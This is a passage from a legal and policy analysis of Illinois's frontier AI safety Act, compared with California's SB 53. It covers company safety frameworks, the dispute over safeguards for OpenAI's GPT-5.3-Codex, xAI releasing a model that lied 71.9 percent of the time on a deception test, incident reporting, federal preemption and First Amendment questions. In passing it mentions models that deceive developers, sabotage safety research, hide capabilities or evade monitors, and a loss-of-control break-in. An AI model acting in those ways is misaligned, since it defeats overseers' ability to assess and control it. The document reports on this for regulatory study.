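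Internal use is another weak spot. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use. OpenAI said testers finished only after a period of "broad internal use", so the company had already taken whatever risk the tests might have revealed.

Companies' disclosures about how they secure model weights vary widely, which shows how much the law leaves to the company. Amazon wrote nearly three pages and named its encryption standards. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". OpenAI's 2026 framework falls between the two. The company encrypts unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access, logs that access and restricts outgoing traffic by default. It does not name the attackers these measures should stop or explain what it means by "unreleased".

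The institute's reviewers also worried about who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment over its executives' objections. SB 53 requires companies to describe their governance but not to give anyone the power to block a deployment.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first serious allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Fortune (2026). The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, however, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but was treating it as if it had.

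The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model rated high. OpenAI had some in place, including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI lacked the required protections against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI says a model needs the extra protections only if it combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it can work for long periods without human help. OpenAI had given this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. Gallagher adds that two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, examined the clause and found no ambiguity.

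Under OpenAI's reading, an important safeguard would also depend on the model's long-range autonomy, which, according to Gallagher, OpenAI admits it has no robust way to evaluate. OpenAI had assumed that the model had dangerous hacking abilities because it could not rule them out. If it had shown the same caution about autonomy, it would have had to add the missing protections.

OpenAI disclosed its interpretation at release rather than after a complaint, so it would be hard to argue that it misled anyone. That would help less against a charge of breaking the framework, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to follow the framework. An honest misreading might therefore still be a violation. It was also unclear whether the *Preparedness Framework* was OpenAI's framework under SB 53, since the company's compliance document did not yet exist.

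Nobody with authority has answered these questions. As of early December 2026, the California Attorney General appears to have announced no lawsuit, penalty or finding over GPT-5.3-Codex, although an investigation could be under way privately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, contains no comparable clause. In it, OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations, so a similar release today would be much harder to challenge.

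### Other alleged breaches

The Midas Project's second allegation against OpenAI concerns the risk tiers promised in the new framework. It is simpler than the first because a reader only has to check whether the tiers appear in OpenAI's reports. OpenAI maintains that it complies with SB 53.

Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard reasoning problems. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. It later said it had also run further safety tests before launch.

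A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. That is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it, and only someone with access to Google's records could confirm it or rule it out. If Gallagher is right, the public used a new model for seven days without the report that SB 53 requires at release.

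The clearest breach came before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually exact rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI replied that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is, if anything, more dangerous when the model can act on its own, as coding models do.

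Under SB 53, a case like xAI's would be far easier to prove than the one against OpenAI, because anyone can compare 71.9 with 50. Exact promises also put pressure on testers. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that its binding commitments had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had given in to this pressure.

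Before the law took effect, ARI predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. So far the public allegations have come from a small watchdog group that read published documents. This part of California's record is a weak guide to Illinois, because an auditor there will see the internal documents and must report material deviations. An auditor could have established within days which model Deep Think ran on, but would have found the ambiguous clause in OpenAI's framework as hard to interpret as anyone else did.

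### The summer's break-ins and the reporting rule

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the first prominent test of SB 53's incident rule. The state said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

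This finding applies almost unchanged to Illinois, because the Act lists the same four kinds of incident. The Act's 72-hour deadline would not have applied to an event that the developer did not have to report.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed monitoring models during training and stronger cybersecurity throughout their development, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). The cybersecurity proposal would go beyond the present duty to describe how the company secures unreleased weights.

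In September, without waiting for an amendment, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On November 18 his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in a release titled *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Less than a year after the disclosure law took effect, the governor who had chosen it over a stricter bill wanted more than disclosure. His political judgment, made in response to alarming events, does not prove that the disclosure duties failed, but it means that Illinois copied a model California is already trying to strengthen.

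Ziosi and co-authors, who support California's approach, concluded in November that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which neither California's nor Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk mentions.

### The confidential channel

California has at least set up a portal, run by Cal OES, for reporting critical safety incidents. Both developers and members of the public can use it, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The California Department of Technology (CDT) directs developers to the portal. CDT has a separate form for public comments on the law's definitions and warns people not to include confidential information.

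No official or company appears to have said publicly how many summaries have come through the portal, how long they were, or whether anyone at Cal OES asked a question about one. A developer that assessed its internal use every quarter and kept to the default schedule would have filed three summaries by the end of September 2026, so five such developers would have filed 15.

Some of that silence is deliberate, because the law makes the summaries confidential. But Cal OES could publish the number of summaries it receives without disclosing their contents, which would show whether companies were filing at all. Michael Chen, who worked on the report by Ziosi and co-authors while at Oxford, has since joined the office, a small sign that it is acquiring the expertise to read the summaries.

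California's first annual report will probably not help much. The text of SB 53 in LegiScan's *CA SB53* requires annual reports from January 1, 2027, but they cover critical safety incidents, not internal-use summaries. If the break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify as an incident, the first report may contain very little. The Illinois Agency's annual report can cover more, so it could state how many summaries the Agency received and which risks came up most often.

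### Whether the law has reduced risk

Evidence from California does not yet show whether duties of this kind work, and better data of the same kind would not settle the question. SB 53 took effect while models were becoming much more capable, so dangerous incidents could increase even if the law works. The absence of a catastrophe in eleven months is weak evidence of the law's effect, because catastrophes on the scale it describes would be rare even without it.

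The same companies faced other pressures at the same time. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the European Union's code of practice as well as for California, so nobody can say which of the two led it to include a given safeguard. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. Such an order probably affects how a company handles its next release more than a $1 million fine would.

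Comparing companies that SB 53 covers with those it does not also shows little about the law's effect, because the difference between them predates it. In the institute's index, the five American developers have frameworks and the other four companies, three Chinese and one French, do not. All five American developers had published theirs before SB 53 took effect.

Even the number of alleged breaches is hard to interpret. Before 2026, a company could skip a test it had never publicly promised, and no outsider would have noticed. As companies publish more promises, watchdogs will find more broken ones, even if the companies are behaving better.

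## Could federal law or the courts displace these duties?

Congress could override most of the Act by statute, and the courts could strike down parts of it. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no such statute and there was no known court challenge. Section 17 of the Act lets a developer follow a federal standard instead.

### Following a federal standard instead

Section 17 tells the Agency to consult the Attorney General and designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents on its website. Each must:

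- set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter, though the reports need not go to Illinois;
- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act's;
- require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter.

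California's test is looser because it looks only at incident reporting, according to WSGR Data Advisor, Wilson Sonsini's blog.

A federal audit must cover incident reporting to qualify, but the Illinois audit does not cover it. A federal law that copied the Illinois audit requirement word for word might therefore fail the audit condition, though the Agency could probably treat the difference as insubstantial.

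A developer that declares its reliance on a designated federal standard is "deemed in compliance with this Act to the extent that" it meets that standard. If the standard had no whistleblower rules, a developer that met all of it would still, on a literal reading, satisfy the whole Act, including the duty to give employees an anonymous reporting channel. The Agency could answer that legislators meant to excuse only the duties that have a federal counterpart, but the text contains no such limit.

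Relying on a federal standard also carries a risk. If the designated standard required incident reports within 24 hours and a developer took 48, the developer would violate the Act, even though 48 hours is well within Illinois's own deadline. It is less clear that the Attorney General could seek a fine, because the penalties section does not list failure to meet a federal standard. The Attorney General might have to argue that the developer had lost the standard's protection and therefore owed Illinois a report it never sent.

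The Agency's duty to designate federal requirements takes effect with the Act on January 1, 2027, but there may be none that qualify. McDonald Hopkins writes of qualifying federal requirements "should they be enacted".

The voluntary framework that President Trump called for in a June 2026 executive order would probably not qualify. It gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, which is not a system for reporting incidents. Section 17 accepts guidance documents, so the framework is not automatically excluded for being voluntary, but the guidance must still *require* audits. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which would also make it hard for the Agency to compare it with the Act. Six companies separately promised the White House that they would hire auditors, but a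 company's promise is not a federal law, regulation or guidance document.

### Pressure from the White House

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. He directed the U.S. Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Under the order, states with burdensome laws could lose some federal broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission was asked to consider a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

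None of this cancels a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge, and the commission can override state law only with authority from Congress, which it may not have over AI models. The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026, is also not binding. *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, describes it as a set of directions to Congress across seven priorities, part of a broader strategy to override state AI rules.

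The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act. But the administration helped to stop a similar bill, Utah's HB 286, which would have required developers above the same computing threshold, with at least $500 million in revenue, to publish safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. Such a letter would have much less effect on a law that a governor has already signed.

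WSGR Data Advisor describes the Illinois Act as broader and more burdensome than the administration appears to want from the states, so a suit remains possible. OpenAI and Anthropic would be awkward plaintiffs because they supported the bill. A trade group such as NetChoice, which opposed the audit and has challenged many state internet laws, seems more likely to sue.

### Bills in Congress

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed it from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Most later proposals would combine preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, with some federal duties.

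Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of March 2026 would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Manatt considered it unlikely to advance in its current form. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years and would require large developers to write and carry out risk plans.

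On July 23 the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is the most direct threat to the Illinois duties. The preemption clause in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the state laws the clause targets.

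That would remove most of the Illinois law's important requirements, including the published framework, the risk summaries, the internal-use summaries and the audit. The whistleblower rules would probably survive because they concern disclosures by employees, not developers. Illinois could also argue that its duty to *comply* with a framework is not a disclosure duty. The meaning of "new" is a bigger uncertainty. If it covers only obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, the Illinois duties would survive. The summary shows that the sponsors intended the opposite, but a court would give more weight to the text.

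The federal duties in the July bill are in several respects stronger than the ones they would replace:

| Subject | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the framework | Ten topics, no minimum standard | Federal rules must set minimum requirements |
| Who counts as large | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months |
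| Theft of model weights | Reportable if somebody is hurt or the theft fits another listed incident | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
| Outside judgment of safety | None required | Licensed organizations assess the very largest developers' safeguards |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the transparency and reporting duties |

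The spending test would cover some laboratories that have raised billions but sold little, though not those with almost no sales. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties, so Illinois would keep some role.

The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow. This version would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Illinois audit and 72-hour deadline could then survive wherever they protected the public better than their federal counterparts. Section 17 would then become useful to developers facing both sets of duties.

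Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block some releases, and override state AI laws. Nobody had published the bill's text by mid-September. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again in the next Congress.

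### One standard, or none

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to replace the state laws with a federal version of their duties. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI seeks the same result through "reverse federalism." Daniel Didech, the Illinois House sponsor, also acknowledged that federal action would be preferable, according to the law firm Akerman.

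Groups that want regulation disagree about the terms of preemption. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the technology industry would "weaponize" it in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. ARI objected that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases.

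Others want to preempt state laws without replacing them with comparable duties. The 2025 moratorium was the clearest example. Its supporters' best argument is that state duties can slow American developers before anyone knows whether those duties reduce risk. California's experience has not settled that question, so the argument has some force against new duties. It is weaker against requiring developers to publish frameworks, which the leading developers were already doing voluntarily.

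Trahan's November change addresses the lawmakers' main objection but provides less of the uniformity that developers want. If Illinois can keep its own audit requirement, a company may still have to satisfy two sets of rules.

### Does the Act compel speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A challenger would argue that Illinois forces developers to publish opinions on two disputed questions: how likely their products are to cause a catastrophe and what response would be adequate. Courts often apply *strict scrutiny* to compelled speech, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

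The state would first cite *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising. The Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. A model's release date plainly fits that description, as does a test result such as the share of jailbreaks the model refused. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a judgment, so the state's *Zauderer* argument would be weaker there.

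In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the federal appeals court that covers Illinois struck down a state rule requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because the sticker conveyed a subjective and controversial opinion. Illinois could point out that the Act, unlike the sticker rule, lets a company choose its own words, so it may write that its models pose hardly any risk.

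That reply failed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned a California law requiring social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional, even though the companies could choose their own definitions. But those reports concerned how companies judged their users' political speech, whereas a framework mostly concerns the dangers of the company's own product and is closer to a safety report on a chemical plant.

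Two California climate laws offer another comparison. One requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the risk-report law during an appeal but let the emissions law go ahead. The order is weak evidence because it gave no reasons and was not a final ruling, but it is consistent with the view that requiring companies to disclose numbers is legally safer than requiring them to disclose assessments of risk.

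On this reasoning, the basic facts in a transparency report, the disclosure statement, and the date and description of an incident should be fairly safe from legal challenge. The risk summaries and the justification for changing a framework are more open to challenge.

The internal-use summaries have a further defense because they are confidential. A developer that sends one to the Agency does not have to say anything to the public, and governments routinely collect private safety reports from businesses. However, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to reports on risks to children that companies had to give California's attorney general on request, even though the state had to keep them confidential. Illinois would answer that those reports made companies judge whether lawful online content was harmful, whereas an internal-use summary might describe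 a model evading its monitors.

A court could reject this argument for the confidential reports but accept it for the published ones. Illinois law generally keeps the valid parts of a statute in force when a court strikes down another part, so a successful challenge to the risk summaries would not necessarily end the audit or incident reporting duties.

### May one state regulate models built in another?

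The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate trade too heavily. The Act does not favor Illinois companies, so a challenger would argue that it regulates laboratories in California and imposes burdens far greater than any local benefit.

Recent precedent makes this difficult. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. It held that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects conduct elsewhere. Developers that already follow the California and New York laws would also find it hard to show that the matching Illinois duties add much burden, with the audit as the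 main exception.

The California law in *Ross* regulated pork sold in California, whereas the Illinois duty to summarize internal use could apply to a model that a company builds and uses entirely in San Francisco and never offers to anyone in Illinois. A challenger could find some support in *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), in which the federal appeals court covering Illinois struck down Indiana rules that prescribed in detail how out-of-state makers of vaping liquid had to run and secure their factories. *Ross* may have since weakened that decision, and the Illinois Act does not prescribe how a laboratory must operate. Even so, the objection is stronger for internal use than for products sold nationwide.

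Illinois would reply that a model in San Francisco could attack a hospital in Chicago, and that its residents have an interest in preventing such attacks wherever the computers are. A court could also avoid much of the problem by adopting Latham & Watkins' reading, which limits the whole Act to companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois.

Congress can permit state regulation that courts would otherwise strike down as a burden on interstate commerce. A federal law that clearly authorized states to keep stronger AI safety rules could therefore protect the Act from a challenge on that ground, but not from a First Amendment challenge.
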